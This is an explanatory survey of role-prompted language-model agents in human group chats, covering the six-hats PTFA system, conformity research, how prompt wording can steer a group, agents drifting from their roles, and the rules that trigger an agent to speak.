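# Role-prompted language-model agents in group discussion and how they steer people

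## What role agents in a group discussion are

Role agents are programs that run on a language model and take part in a human group discussion, each keeping to one stance or way of thinking. In *Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with volunteers at a university. Three people have twenty minutes to agree, by text chat, on a film to watch together, and six agents may join in. One agent supplies facts, one asks people how they feel about a suggestion, one points out drawbacks, one points out benefits, one offers new ideas, and one keeps the discussion in order.

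At that point any of the agents might post. The drawbacks agent could point out that people rarely find the same things funny. The ideas agent could suggest a horror comedy, making horror an option again. The three people have limited time, and they have to read each post even if they then ignore it. They may well end up with a better film, but they may also end up with a different one because of how a programmer worded six sets of instructions, and they would have no easy way of telling which had happened.

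### One model under several names

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. Developers direct a model with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. A very simple one might be "Look for risks in whatever the group proposes, and keep it to two sentences." The model receives the system prompt again for each reply, and the people in the chat normally don't see it. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. In a group discussion, the agent mostly reads the chat and posts to it, and it can do so without anyone typing a request.

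A single model can play six agents in a discussion. The software can send it the same transcript six times, each time with a different system prompt, and post each reply under a different name. People seem ready to infer separate agents from such surface differences. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early study of how people judge computers, found in its experiments that people treated different voices as distinct agents.

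Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that each person in a human group is a separate source of knowledge, whereas anyone can set up several agents on the same data. The number of agents that give an opinion is therefore not evidence that the opinion is right. Agents are given different roles because different prompts can bring out different considerations, but a mistake in the underlying model is likely to affect all the agents.

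### Facilitators, participants and advisers

Designers give these agents different roles, and the term "facilitator" is used loosely. A facilitator, human or artificial, manages how a group discusses and has no declared stake in the result. It can ask a quiet member for a view or announce that three minutes remain, but it doesn't argue for any option. A participant with a stance argues for a position, such as caution or opposition to the leading option. An adviser speaks only when asked. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) deals with a related arrangement, advice from several AI systems at once.

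By these definitions, the system that Gu and colleagues call a facilitation agent combines three roles. The agent that keeps order is a facilitator, and the one that looks for drawbacks is a participant with a stance. The system acted as an adviser when it supplied a fact that someone had asked for.

Someone who asks for advice chooses when to ask and what to ask, and can stop asking, but someone in a chat with six role agents doesn't choose when the agents speak or what they speak about. Experiments on advisers, or on a single neutral facilitator, are therefore only indirect evidence about role agents in open discussion.

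The case for adding role agents starts with common problems in meetings, such as a few people doing most of the talking. A good facilitator can correct for that, and Gu and colleagues list equitable participation among the reasons groups need one. But skilled facilitators are scarce, and they have to know both the subject and the language of the discussion. Older automated facilitators mostly followed fixed rules and adapted poorly to a live discussion, while a language model can at least respond to what people wrote.

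Groups also agree too early, sometimes because of who spoke first. In *Six Thinking Hats*, Edward de Bono (2000) advised against opening some meetings by asking people how they feel, because once the boss has expressed a feeling, everyone else may feel the need to agree. An agent has no boss and no career to protect, so it is an obvious choice for the role of objector.

### De Bono's six hats

The six agents in the film discussion are based on de Bono's method, which assigns a coloured hat to each of six ways of thinking. White is for facts and figures, red for feelings, black for caution and weaknesses, yellow for benefits, and green for new ideas. Blue is for managing the session, which includes settling what the group will think about at the start and stating the outcome and next steps at the end.

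A chair can call for one hat in passing or run several in sequence. In a sequence, everyone uses the same hat, and only the leader or facilitator may change it. A member may not ask to switch to the black hat, because that would take the group back to ordinary argument. De Bono allowed about a minute per person under each hat, with extra time if people were still making real points. The red hat gets less time because people state their feelings without explaining them. When a group assesses an idea, the yellow hat comes before the black, because people who have already seen some value in the idea have much more reason to try to overcome its difficulties than people who began with the difficulties.

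All this is meant to take the contest out of discussion. The De Bono Group's *Reading on Parallel Thinking* contrasts two people who attack each other's positions with the same two people wearing each hat together. Someone who dislikes a plan still has to find something good about it when yellow comes round, and may change their mind on the way. (The De Bono Group promotes the method commercially, so its list of benefits deserves some discount.)

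Role agents differ from human participants in that each is designed to keep one perspective throughout. A black-hat agent wears the black hat from the first message to the last, while other agents wear the other five and the people wear whichever they like. Health Education England's *six thinking hats*, a guide for health service staff, advises organisers to discourage people from describing themselves as a particular hat. Syracuse University's *6 Thinking Hats* (2015) gives a reason: people in groups already tend to feel stuck with one perspective, which limits what they and the group can explore. Gu and colleagues use de Bono's phrase "parallel thinking" to mean six roles running in parallel alongside the people, whereas de Bono meant people thinking in parallel with one another.

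Because each agent keeps one hat throughout, the black-hat agent can object while everyone else is still collecting ideas, which de Bono's discipline is meant to prevent. Yellow no longer reliably comes before black. The human members also no longer have to look for the benefits of an idea they dislike, because an agent will do it for them. Gu and colleagues count that as a gain, since the hats can be tiring for participants and agents could do some of the work. It could just as well be a loss if people change their minds by doing the exercise themselves. We can therefore infer little about six agents with fixed hats from evidence that the hats help people who wear them in turn.

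De Bono warned that whoever picks the hats as the meeting goes along "may be seen to be manipulating the meeting" toward an outcome they want, and he recommended that beginners fix the sequence in advance. This worry does apply to role agents, but much of the power to steer the meeting shifts to whoever writes the prompts and the rules for speaking, who is usually not in the meeting.

### The devil's advocate and Asch's lines

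A permanent black-hat agent is closer to the devil's advocate than to anything in de Bono. A devil's advocate is a group member who takes on the job of arguing against the favoured option, whatever they privately think of it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official was assigned to argue against candidates for sainthood. The role is meant to help the group find flaws in its plan before committing to it, and to make it easier for members with real doubts to speak up once someone else has started. Its weakness is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part and can discount the objections.

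Some of the best-known evidence on what a lone dissenter can do comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who was mainly trying to measure how often people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated one student among several others who were working for him. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, and the student spoke next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three quarters of an inch. Students who judged the lines alone made errors on under 1% of these rounds, while the 123 students who faced the majority made errors on 36.8%. A quarter of the 123 never gave way, and roughly another quarter gave way on eight or more of the 12 rounds.

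Recent papers give different figures for the conformity rate in Asch's experiments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tests whether language models conform to one another, and *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present such studies, both put it at about 32%. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, give 36.8%, which matches Asch's 1956 monograph. *LLMs Trust Their Own* takes its figure from Asch's first report, in 1951, which covered fewer students, so the two figures probably describe different samples. Asch's 1955 article for Scientific American, *Opinions and Social Pressure*, gives 31.8%, but only for majorities of exactly three.

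The gap hardly matters in practice. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern and found 33% conformity, or 25% when correct answers earned money. They cite a review of 44 close replications that averaged 25%. They also found 38% conformity on political questions, which are closer to what groups discuss than line lengths are.

The variations in Asch's 1955 article are more useful here than the headline rate. A single opponent barely swayed anyone. Two opponents produced errors on 13.6% of rounds and three on 31.8%, and adding more, up to fifteen, made little difference. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors still dropped, to 9%, when Asch planted a dissenter whose answers were even more wrong than the majority's, so much of the effect came from breaking the unanimity. That is encouraging for devil's advocates, with the large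 reservation that Asch's subjects had no reason to think the dissenter was playing a role. When a partner who had answered correctly for six rounds joined the majority, the subject's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner.

### Two reasons to go along

Asch's interviews revealed more than one motive for giving in. Some subjects quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Deutsch and Gerard supplied terms for this difference in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under normative influence, which is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another," people go along to fit in or avoid exclusion. Under informational influence, which is influence "to accept information obtained from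 another as evidence about reality," they go along because the agreement of others seems to be evidence. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say things they do not believe to please a group, or accept a fact from an opponent they have no wish to please.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with students at New York University. In one condition, students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw the supposed answers of three others as lights on a panel. They made an average of 5.92 errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24. In another condition, students had the same setup but were told that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 such errors. The lights carried the same information in both conditions, so the extra errors look like normative influence.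 Seven of the fifteen team members mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others, even though the way to help the team was to answer correctly. The groups were very small (13 and 15 students), but the difference is large.

Nobody had given those answers; an accomplice was working the lights. But the students thought the answers came from people, whereas members of a chat with openly labelled agents know that the agents' answers do not.

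### Treating computers as people

A long line of research suggests that people respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported experiments in which people with plenty of computer experience applied social rules to computers. For example, they trusted praise of a computer's work more when it came from another computer than when it came from the computer itself. In a politeness experiment, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they answered on that computer than when they answered the same questions on another machine or on paper. Nass and colleagues went on to predict that people would treat computers as teammates, a position similar to that of a role agent in a chat.

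It is less clear whether the effect has lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treat desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may only hold for emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect still applies to chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than desktop computers do. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper did not test it, and if Heyselaar is right, the effect will fade once chatbots are no longer new.

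*More Isn't Always Better* surveys research on conformity to machines and also finds mixed results. On simple perceptual tasks, people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to other people. On uncertain tasks, such as reading someone's emotions, informational conformity toward robots gets stronger. Three people choosing a film are probably nearer to the second case, because they have no objectively correct answer to check. However, one study suggests that users see AI as a search or calculation tool and do not take agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability, which is roughly correct when the agents all run on one model.

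## How role prompts are written, and whether agents keep to them

The prompts must contain whatever makes one role agent cautious and another inventive. In *PTFA*, Gu, Li and colleagues describe the prompts of the six agents that joined the film discussion. PTFA stands for Parallel Thinking-based Facilitation Agent, their name for the whole system.

### General and specific instructions

Gu and colleagues wrote the prompts at two levels. The general level gives an agent the background of the discussion, its role and the overall aim, which is to guide people toward consensus and keep the discussion balanced. The specific level has the agent judge from moment to moment how the conversation is going and step in when, for example, people have drifted off topic, left a conflict unresolved or made a point worth developing. It also requires replies to be short, relevant and suited to the current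 phase of the discussion.

The general level already contains a conflict, because consensus is the aim of all six agents, including the black hat, whose job is to find fault. When two people have settled on a film and the third is wavering, a new objection fits the black hat's role but works against its aim. Gu and colleagues don't say whether the role or the aim should take priority, so the choice is left to the model each time.

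The specific level leaves a lot to the model too. A programmer can't define "topic drift" in advance. If someone starts talking about an actor's other films, that may be a digression, or it may be a way of finding out what the others like, and the agent has to decide which. (It can also stay out of it, by returning a one-word reply that the software hides.)

### The six sample sentences

Each agent also has situational prompts, which are sample sentences for a particular kind of moment. Gu and colleagues print one for each hat.

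| Hat | When the agent should step in | How the sample sentence asks or opens | What the agent supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | People need facts, or make claims without support | "Could you clarify the exact figures or facts related to this issue?" | Whatever data it finds relevant |
| Red | The talk touches on personal feelings | "How are we feeling about this issue right now?" | A remark that the moment is emotional |
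| Black | The group may be missing a risk or flaw | "Have we considered the potential downsides?" | A risk |
| Yellow | The discussion could use some optimism | "Looking at the bright side" | Praise for the idea under discussion |
| Green | The talk has stalled or needs a new approach | "What if we approached this from a different angle?" | A new idea |
| Blue | The discussion needs structure or direction | "It seems like we're getting off track." | The point to focus on |

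Only the red hat's sentence leaves the answer to the people, though in it the agent begins by calling the moment emotional, which they may not have noticed. Under the red hat's standing instruction, the agent is instead supposed to give a short, intuitive perspective of its own. Depending on which of the two the model follows, the agent either asks people for their feelings or offers its own gut reaction, which has little value when the subject is a horror film and the reaction is a program's.

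The white, black and green hats ask a question and then answer it in the same post. That is fine for the white hat, because if nobody in the group knows how long a film is, guessing won't help. The black hat, though, has to pick one of the many risks in any plan, and the group then focuses on that one. The green hat adds another option, which people then have to consider or reject.

The yellow hat's sentence contains no question and presupposes that the idea, whatever it is, has exciting opportunities. If people are choosing among three films and the agent speaks while they are discussing the second, it promotes only that film.

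The blue hat's sentence probably has the most influence on the result, because it looks procedural, and people have less reason to be wary of a procedural remark than of an objection from the black hat. But the blue hat is judging content when it says the group is off track and when it fills in the "key point" itself. A facilitator without a stake in the result could just ask which point people want to take up next.

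All six sentences also use "we". The agent talks as a member of the group, though it won't be watching the film.

### Stances, jobs and characters

Some role prompts are simpler than the hats and assign a side instead of a way of thinking. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated debates between agents whose prompts began with lines like "You are a debater who supports the given topic." Such an agent starts with its conclusion and only has to find reasons for it. That makes it crude, but also easy for people to allow for, provided they know which side it is on.

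An agent given the black hat role often favors the status quo, even though the role is nominally neutral. Groups usually discuss proposals for change, and an agent that looks for flaws in proposals will rarely look for flaws in doing nothing.

The most common kind of role is a job or a character. *YES AND* (Ghosh and Rintel, 2025) presents a system built at Microsoft Research for one person who needs ideas but has no suitable colleagues to ask. Its agents are a designer, a machine-learning researcher, an engineer and a "Sage" who sums up at the end. The designer's prompt includes an extensive background in user-centred design. The agent is instructed to give a technical and thorough reply to the last message in at most 30 words, either as a comment or as a question to one teammate or the user.

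The word limit came from experience with long replies. In an example without a limit, Ghosh and Rintel gave the engineer agent one sentence about testing a button on a phone app, and it returned about 500 words on infrastructure, data storage, user segments and statistics. With a limit of 50 words, it covered the main points in a short paragraph. A person can skim one long reply, but if six agents wrote at that length in a group chat, the human participants' messages would be hard to find.

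Ghosh and Rintel prompt the Sage to look over the whole conversation and create the solution that is "most positively impactful for society and business." The Sage therefore writes its own proposal, to a standard the user never chose, instead of reporting what the others said, though a group expects a summary to contain its own views. In one of their example chats, it proposed a product named InsightGraph AI. That may delight a lone user who asked for ideas, but in a group that is still divided, the same prompt would produce a decision that nobody had made. Ghosh and Rintel say they have not yet tested whether the system helps anyone's creativity.

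*The Virtual Roundtable* (Dorn, Khan and Mumford, 2026), a paper from Meta, uses role prompts that are closer to fiction. Its system simulates a brainstorming session with 13 characters and no people. The researchers asked a language model to write each character as "a sharp, vivid character sketch" of 60 to 80 words rather than a list of traits. The Busy Working Parent, for example, practises "ruthless prioritization" and drafts emails mentally while packing lunches. Each character's sketch goes into every prompt it receives for the rest of the session.

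The characters get three short lines of guidance on what to do at each stage. They are to discuss the topic openly, then submit ideas if they feel inspired, then vote for an idea if it resonates with them. A separate facilitator agent watches for groupthink and for characters who talk too much. It contributes no ideas and says nothing by default. This makes it closer to a facilitator in the strict sense than PTFA's blue hat is, although keeping facilitation separate from contributing ideas is easier for Dorn and colleagues, since their facilitator never has to deal with a confused or annoyed human.

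The topic was how smart glasses could make life easier. The winning idea, a mode that keeps all processing on the device for privacy, came from the Tech Enthusiast, which had earlier proposed sending some of the work to remote servers. The agent's own summary attributes the change to objections from the Homebody, the Retired Empty Nester and the Travel Enthusiast. Dorn and colleagues treat summaries like this as evidence of real deliberation, but they are weak evidence because a language model asked where an idea came from will give a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

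In *LLM Discussion*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had four agents on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, discuss creative tasks such as finding new uses for a fork. One set of roles was the six hats. The other was ten roles that GPT-4 made up, including a Visionary Millionaire, a Startup Founder, an Environmentalist, a Digital Nomad and a Futurist. Each role had a speciality and a prompt of a few sentences. Most of the prompts address the agent directly, but the Academic's describes what "they" can contribute, as if it were about somebody else.

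The roles affected the agents' ideas. When asked about an umbrella, the Futurist suggested combining it with virtual reality and the Environmentalist suggested a shelter for wildlife, while agents without roles suggested trays and silly hats.

That example also shows how a character can carry a stance that nobody wrote down as one. GPT-4 wrote that the Environmentalist's mission is to "champion eco-friendly solutions", which will favour some options whenever they differ in their effect on the environment. The Visionary Millionaire's prompt asks for financially viable ideas. A designer knows which side a debater will take, but both the designer and the people in the chat have to guess what the model associates with a Busy Working Parent.

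### A worked example

Suppose the five trustees of a village library have half an hour, in a group chat, to decide whether to open on Sundays for a six-month trial. They have £4,000 and eleven volunteers. A designer wants to give them three role agents, and starts with a general part that all three share:

> Five trustees are deciding whether their library should open on Sundays for a six-month trial. They have £4,000, eleven volunteers and thirty minutes. The decision is theirs, and they may decide against the trial. Write at most two sentences. If you have nothing new to add, reply PASS.

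Each agent then gets its own part:

> **Risk agent.** Look for risks in every option, including staying closed on Sundays. Name one risk at a time and say what you base it on.

> **Ideas agent.** While the trustees are collecting options, help them find more. Once they start to compare options, reply PASS unless a trustee asks you for an idea.

> **Process agent.** Track the time and every option a trustee has named. Do not rank or drop any options.

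Without the phrase "including staying closed on Sundays", the risk agent would examine only the trial, and every risk it found would count in favour of leaving things as they are. The general part of the prompt doesn't mention consensus, so the risk agent has no second aim that conflicts with its role.

The ideas agent has a stopping rule because PTFA's green and blue hats kept asking for suggestions until the end, even though their prompts described a second phase for reaching agreement. The new rule is more specific, but it is still only a line in a prompt, and the model could miss when the discussion moves from collecting ideas to comparing them.

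The designer also needs some situational prompts. Here are three, each with a version that differs by a phrase.

| Moment | Question | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees are close to agreeing | Which risks do you want to check before you decide? | Which risks do you have to check before you decide? |
| Nobody has posted for two minutes | Is there an option nobody has named yet? | Is there an option nobody has named yet, such as late opening on Thursdays? |
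| The talk has moved on to the broken photocopier | Which point do you want to settle next? | Do you want to settle the volunteer rota next? |

Every sentence in the last column is still a question, so a designer can't check for pushes by looking for question marks. In the first row, "want" becomes "have". Trustees who have no worries left can answer the milder version with "none", but the version in the last column implies that it is too early to decide. In the second row, the agent appears only to ask for an option but also adds one, late opening on Thursdays, and someone then has to give a reason for taking it off the list. In the third row, the agent picks the next topic. If finding volunteers is the weakest part of the plan, the trustees will now spend some of their remaining time on it, which they might otherwise have chosen to do themselves.

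Agents are sometimes right to push. If the library's insurance doesn't cover a volunteer who works alone, the risk agent should say so rather than ask whether anyone has thought about insurance. An agent that could only ask questions would be of little use to people who lack information. Pushing becomes a problem when an agent appears to be helping with procedure but is deciding what matters most or what happens next. Gu and colleagues did not test different wordings against each other, so their study doesn't show how much a single phrase moves a real group.

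*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a simulation without people, used a loaded phrase in its prompts. Most of its agents had a private belief against some policy, a line about what others supposedly thought, and the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." The agents that supported the policy had the goal of sharing their genuine support. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents. The paper presents this as a sign that the result is robust. The rate could also have stayed in that range because the agents were following the instruction to fit in, which was the same for every group size.

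### Agents that lose their role

Even a well-written role prompt can stop guiding an agent during a discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, studied this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so their exact rates are out of date, but the design is good. They gave agents nationalities and asked them questions from international opinion polls, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent first answered in private. They dropped any agent whose answer didn't fit the poll results for its country, then put the rest into groups of five. They told some groups to debate and defend their views, and others to collaborate. Afterwards each agent answered the question again in private.

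In the debates, agents claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.12% of messages. In one debate, a Spanish agent began a post with "As the French agent" and argued for admitting Ukraine, although the group had no French agent. The Polish agent then included the French agent's position in a summary of the debate. The true rate may well be higher, because the search only found agents that explicitly stated the wrong identity and would have missed any that started to argue like someone else without saying so.

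The rate in the collaborating groups was only 0.26%, so the instruction to stand firm seems to have made agents less stable. Their final answers showed the same pattern. After debates, 15.59% of the private opinions matched neither the agent's original answer nor anything any agent had said, compared with 8.85% after collaboration.

Agents also changed their answers often. When one agent disagreed with the other four, it gave a different private answer after the debate 53% of the time. When all five started with different answers, 81% of agents changed theirs. The first speaker had an outsize effect on the group's final answer, but first speakers also tended to shift toward the others' likely views before anyone else spoke, just from seeing who was in the group. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't clearly separate its role from the rest of the text it is given. The prompt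 also includes the other agents' nationalities, and each may bring out the opinions associated with it.

Peer pressure doesn't explain all of these changes, since in groups where all five agents started with the same answer, 29% of agents gave a different one after the debate. These results don't show how often agents would change their answers without seeing anyone else's. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents without roles, picking out the questions on which they disagreed, and asking each agent to reconsider without showing it the others' answers. The agents changed 37% of their answers. When agents that had kept their answers could see what the others had chosen, they switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time.

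Other agents do affect answers, but a large share of the changes would have happened without them. That share depends on the model. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. It also depends on the prompt's wording. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked only to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. These were mostly hard questions with a right answer, and an agent with a role to defend might change its answers more or less often.

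Choi and colleagues ran more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics, including basic income and the death penalty. After each of a debate's three turns, a GPT-4o agent instructed to stay strictly neutral picked the debater it found most persuasive.

When two agents argued for the proposal and one against, the neutral agent sided with the supporters in 63.5% of turns in one version of the set-up and 72.1% in another. With one supporter and two opponents, those figures fell to 39.4% and 42.2%. The neutral agent also tended to side with debaters that ran on a larger model. In one-to-one debates, it sided with the supporter in 74.3% of turns when the supporter had the larger model, and 39.8% when the opponent did. When a single debater on a larger model faced two on a smaller one, the neutral agent sided with the single debater in 66% of turns if it argued for the proposal and about 58%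 if it argued against.

Choi and colleagues describe this as conformity to the majority and to the more intelligent side, which goes a bit beyond the evidence. Their neutral agent had to name a winner every turn, so it couldn't stay undecided, and two debaters get to make more arguments than one. A fair human judge might lean toward the side that had said more. Even if this isn't conformity, it matters in practice. If a designer adds a second agent on one side of a question, an agent with a neutral role is likely to move toward that side, and a facilitator that has moved will choose different "key points".

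The neutral agent also had preferences on particular topics before the debates, even though Choi and colleagues gave it balanced arguments for and against each proposal and let it decline to choose. To account for this, they ran each comparison in both directions, which is sensible in an experiment but not possible for a library's trustees.

### How different the agents really are

Even if every agent stays in role, six roles may not bring six sets of opinions. To check how varied their 13 characters were, Dorn and colleagues used software to turn each character sketch into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely each pair of lists matched. A score of 1 would mean that the software found no difference in meaning between two sketches. The scores averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.54 for the Sports Fan and the Retired Empty Nester to 0.83 for the Travel Enthusiast and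 the Weekend Adventurer. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the characters are meaningfully different. That may be true, but the scores compare the descriptions, not what the agents went on to say, and agents with different descriptions can still express similar opinions.

Lu and colleagues gave single agents each of their 16 roles and had ChatGPT rate the originality of the uses the agents found for everyday objects, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ran from 3.43 for the Social Entrepreneur to 3.86 for the Futurist, and an agent with no role got 3.47. The six hats were even closer together, between 3.58 and 3.71. Only the black hat stood out, with about 6.5 usable ideas per task against 8.3 to 8.9 for the others, as one would expect of an agent that had to look for flaws. Equal scores don't prove that the ideas were the same, since a wildlife shelter and a virtual-reality umbrella could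 both get a 4.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) comes closest to measuring the right thing. Yao asked seven models 100 questions from real users on subjects such as religion, gender and economic systems. The prompts described the same 20 people in varying detail, from a one-sentence occupation ("You are an elementary school teacher") to a life story of about 150 words. Software split the answers into separate opinions, measured how much they differed in meaning, and counted the distinct kinds.

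The one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and on three models it made the opinions less varied. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a broad range of associations, which further details then narrow to a stereotype. Human judges also found the answers from the one-line prompts broader more often than those from the more detailed prompts, but the difference could be due to chance. The full life story recovered some variety, though not much for its length. So Dorn and colleagues' character sketches of 60 to 80 words may make the characters more fun to read without making their ideas more varied than "You are a working parent" would.

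Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Assigning personality traits, such as "analytical and cautious", helped, but only about 37% as much as assigning occupations. Yao didn't test the six hats, which look more like traits than jobs. They may therefore be a fairly weak way to get different opinions out of one model, although, unlike traits, they also specify what an agent should look for.

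The most important result for group discussion is that agents seem to lose much of the variety their roles gave them when they can read each other's posts. When each character answered alone, the full life stories raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% over a model with no character, and by 82% when each also took two follow-up questions. In a three-round discussion among five agents, the gain was only 15%. The comparison is imperfect because the discussions used 5 characters and the separate answers used 20, but the result fits with what Baltaji and colleagues saw.

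Yao also told the agents in a discussion to look for disagreement, but their opinions ended up no further apart than under neutral instructions. Telling them to seek agreement did bring their opinions closer together. So a designer can easily make agents' opinions more alike with a line in the prompt, but a line asking them to disagree may have little effect.

After allowing for chance, about half the kinds of opinion that agents gave in separate interviews never appeared in their group discussions, and the reverse was also true. A designer could therefore collect each agent's view before it reads the others', then let it join the chat. That would produce more opinions than the trustees have time to read, so someone, or some agent, would have to choose which to post.

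## What makes an agent speak

A language model runs only when software sends it a request, which includes the role prompt. Unlike a person in a meeting, it can't decide to speak at any moment, so a designer has to choose the trigger, the rule or event that sets off each request. The model then either writes a message or returns a silence output, a reply that the software hides from the group.

With a single user, an agent speaks when the user sends a message. In a group, most messages don't call on anyone in particular to reply. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, used a collection of group chats in which annotators had marked who each message was for. About 5% of the messages were for one particular person, and the rest were open to everybody. When given the last five messages and asked who would speak next, GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the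 time if the latest message had singled someone out. If it hadn't, GPT-4o was right 12.1% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Newer models may do better, but probably not by much, because the next speaker in an open discussion is whoever has something to say, and the transcript often doesn't show who that is.

Typed chat also lacks the end-of-turn cue that voice assistants listen for. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which is about agents that play the party game Werewolf, points out that a typed message is complete as soon as it appears. The agent therefore has to decide at every moment whether to contribute.

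### Timers and the hidden "Good"

The simplest trigger is a timer. PTFA, the six-hat system by Gu and colleagues, prompts its agents every 30 seconds. If the model judges that the conversation is going well without help, it returns the word "Good", which the software filters out before anyone sees it.

Gu and colleagues don't state whether the software asks all six agents at each check or only some of them. If it asks all six, the 40 checks in a 20-minute discussion produce 240 decisions about whether to speak. If the agents speak in 10% of them, the group gets 24 messages, more than one a minute. To send at most 8 messages, the agents would have to stay silent in at least 232 of the 240 decisions, or about 97%.

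The messages may also arrive in clumps. If the software sends all six agents the same transcript at once, none of them can see what the others are about to post. With each agent speaking 10% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more would post together at about 11% of the checks, or four or five times in the discussion. Six agents on one model would probably post together more often, since a remark that prompts one of them to speak is likely to prompt another. In pilot sessions for *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which put agents with assigned values into group discussions, people were uncomfortable when agents suddenly posted a lot of text, and the designers added a delay before and after each agent's message. The delay spreads the messages out but doesn't reduce how much people have to read.

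"Good" is also a slightly awkward output for silence because it is a verdict on the discussion, so a black-hat agent has to call the discussion good to stay quiet. The trustees' agents in the library example reply PASS if they have nothing new to add, which is a narrower judgment and probably an easier one. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces even narrower instructions for agents in group chats, which tell the agent to stay silent when people are only bantering, when someone has already answered, or when its reply would amount to "yeah" or "nice".

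### Pauses, repetition and direct address

PTFA also prompts its agents to draw people back in, with suggestions or requests to say more, when they have been inactive for a while or their contributions lack variety. Liu and colleagues' system responds to inactivity too, which it defines as ten seconds without a message.

Ten seconds is a very short silence in typed chat. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs half a minute for a 20-word reply, so a silent chat may be one in which all three people are busy writing. Silence is an unreliable cue in speech too. Liu and colleagues note that pauses within one person's turn are typically longer than the gaps between speakers. Lack of variety is also ambiguous. Three people who keep naming comedies may be stuck, or they may have found that they all want to see one.

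Direct address, where someone names the agent or asks it a question, leaves much less doubt about whether it should speak. Software can often detect when a message is for a particular person. A version of GPT-3.5 that Liu and colleagues trained to output either a name or "anyone" was right 81% of the time. In a chat with several role agents, direct address also lets people choose the role, for instance by asking the risk agent for risks once they have a plan. An agent that speaks only when addressed acts as an adviser, but it can't mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about, and calling on it repeatedly interrupts the discussion.

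### Scoring the urge to speak

Liu and colleagues wanted an agent to speak when it had something worth saying. To learn how people decide this, they had 24 volunteers chat in groups of three, then review the transcript and explain why they had spoken or held back. Relevance came up most, with 77 mentions, followed by gaps in what the group knew and whether the person had been talking too much compared with the others, with 33 mentions each. The researchers turned the answers into eight criteria and built them into a system called Inner Thoughts.

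The system runs through the same steps after each new message and after each ten-second pause:

1. The software searches the agent's stored notes for those closest in meaning to the latest message.
2. The model writes a few "thoughts" of under 15 words each. Some are quick reactions, and others draw on the notes.
3. For each thought, the model gives reasons for and against saying it, then rates the motivation to say it from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues found that asking for both sorts of reason made inflated ratings less common.
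4. The software turns the rating into a score and compares it with a threshold.

The score uses the probability that the model assigns to each rating, and it rises by 2% for every step since the agent last spoke:

score = (p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + p₃ × 3 + p₄ × 4 + p₅ × 5) × 1.02ⁿ

Here p₃ is the probability of a rating of 3, and n is the number of steps the agent has been silent. If anyone may speak next, the agent posts its best thought when the score reaches the threshold. If somebody has just asked someone else a question, the score has to reach a separate threshold for interrupting. A setting also lets the agent occasionally post a quick reaction when no thought has scored high enough.

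Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4. The score is 3.4, below a threshold of 4.09, so the agent stays silent. After ten silent steps, the same thought scores 4.14 because the agent has been quiet, and the agent posts it. Liu and colleagues assume that people who have been quiet for a long time feel more need to take part. That is reasonable for small talk but strange for a risk agent. If the plan is sound and the agent has rightly kept quiet, it will eventually raise a risk that wasn't worth raising before, just because it has been silent.

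Human judges preferred the Inner Thoughts conversations 82% of the time over those from a system that predicted the next speaker. These were casual chats among four agents, with no people taking part. The two systems also chose what to say differently, so it isn't clear how much of the preference was due to timing.

Liu and colleagues then had 12 people, in pairs, chat with one agent at three settings. Six people liked the moderately active agent best, four chose the one that talked almost non-stop, and two chose the selective one, which seven people called the worst. The thresholds for the moderate and selective agents were 3.59 and 4.09 (the moderate one could also post some quick reactions), so a fairly small change in settings made a noticeable difference. The researchers set these thresholds by trial and error. Their subjects were chatting about hobbies and travel, and an agent that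 rarely speaks adds little to that kind of conversation. Trustees with half an hour to make a decision might well prefer the selective agent, especially in a group of six.

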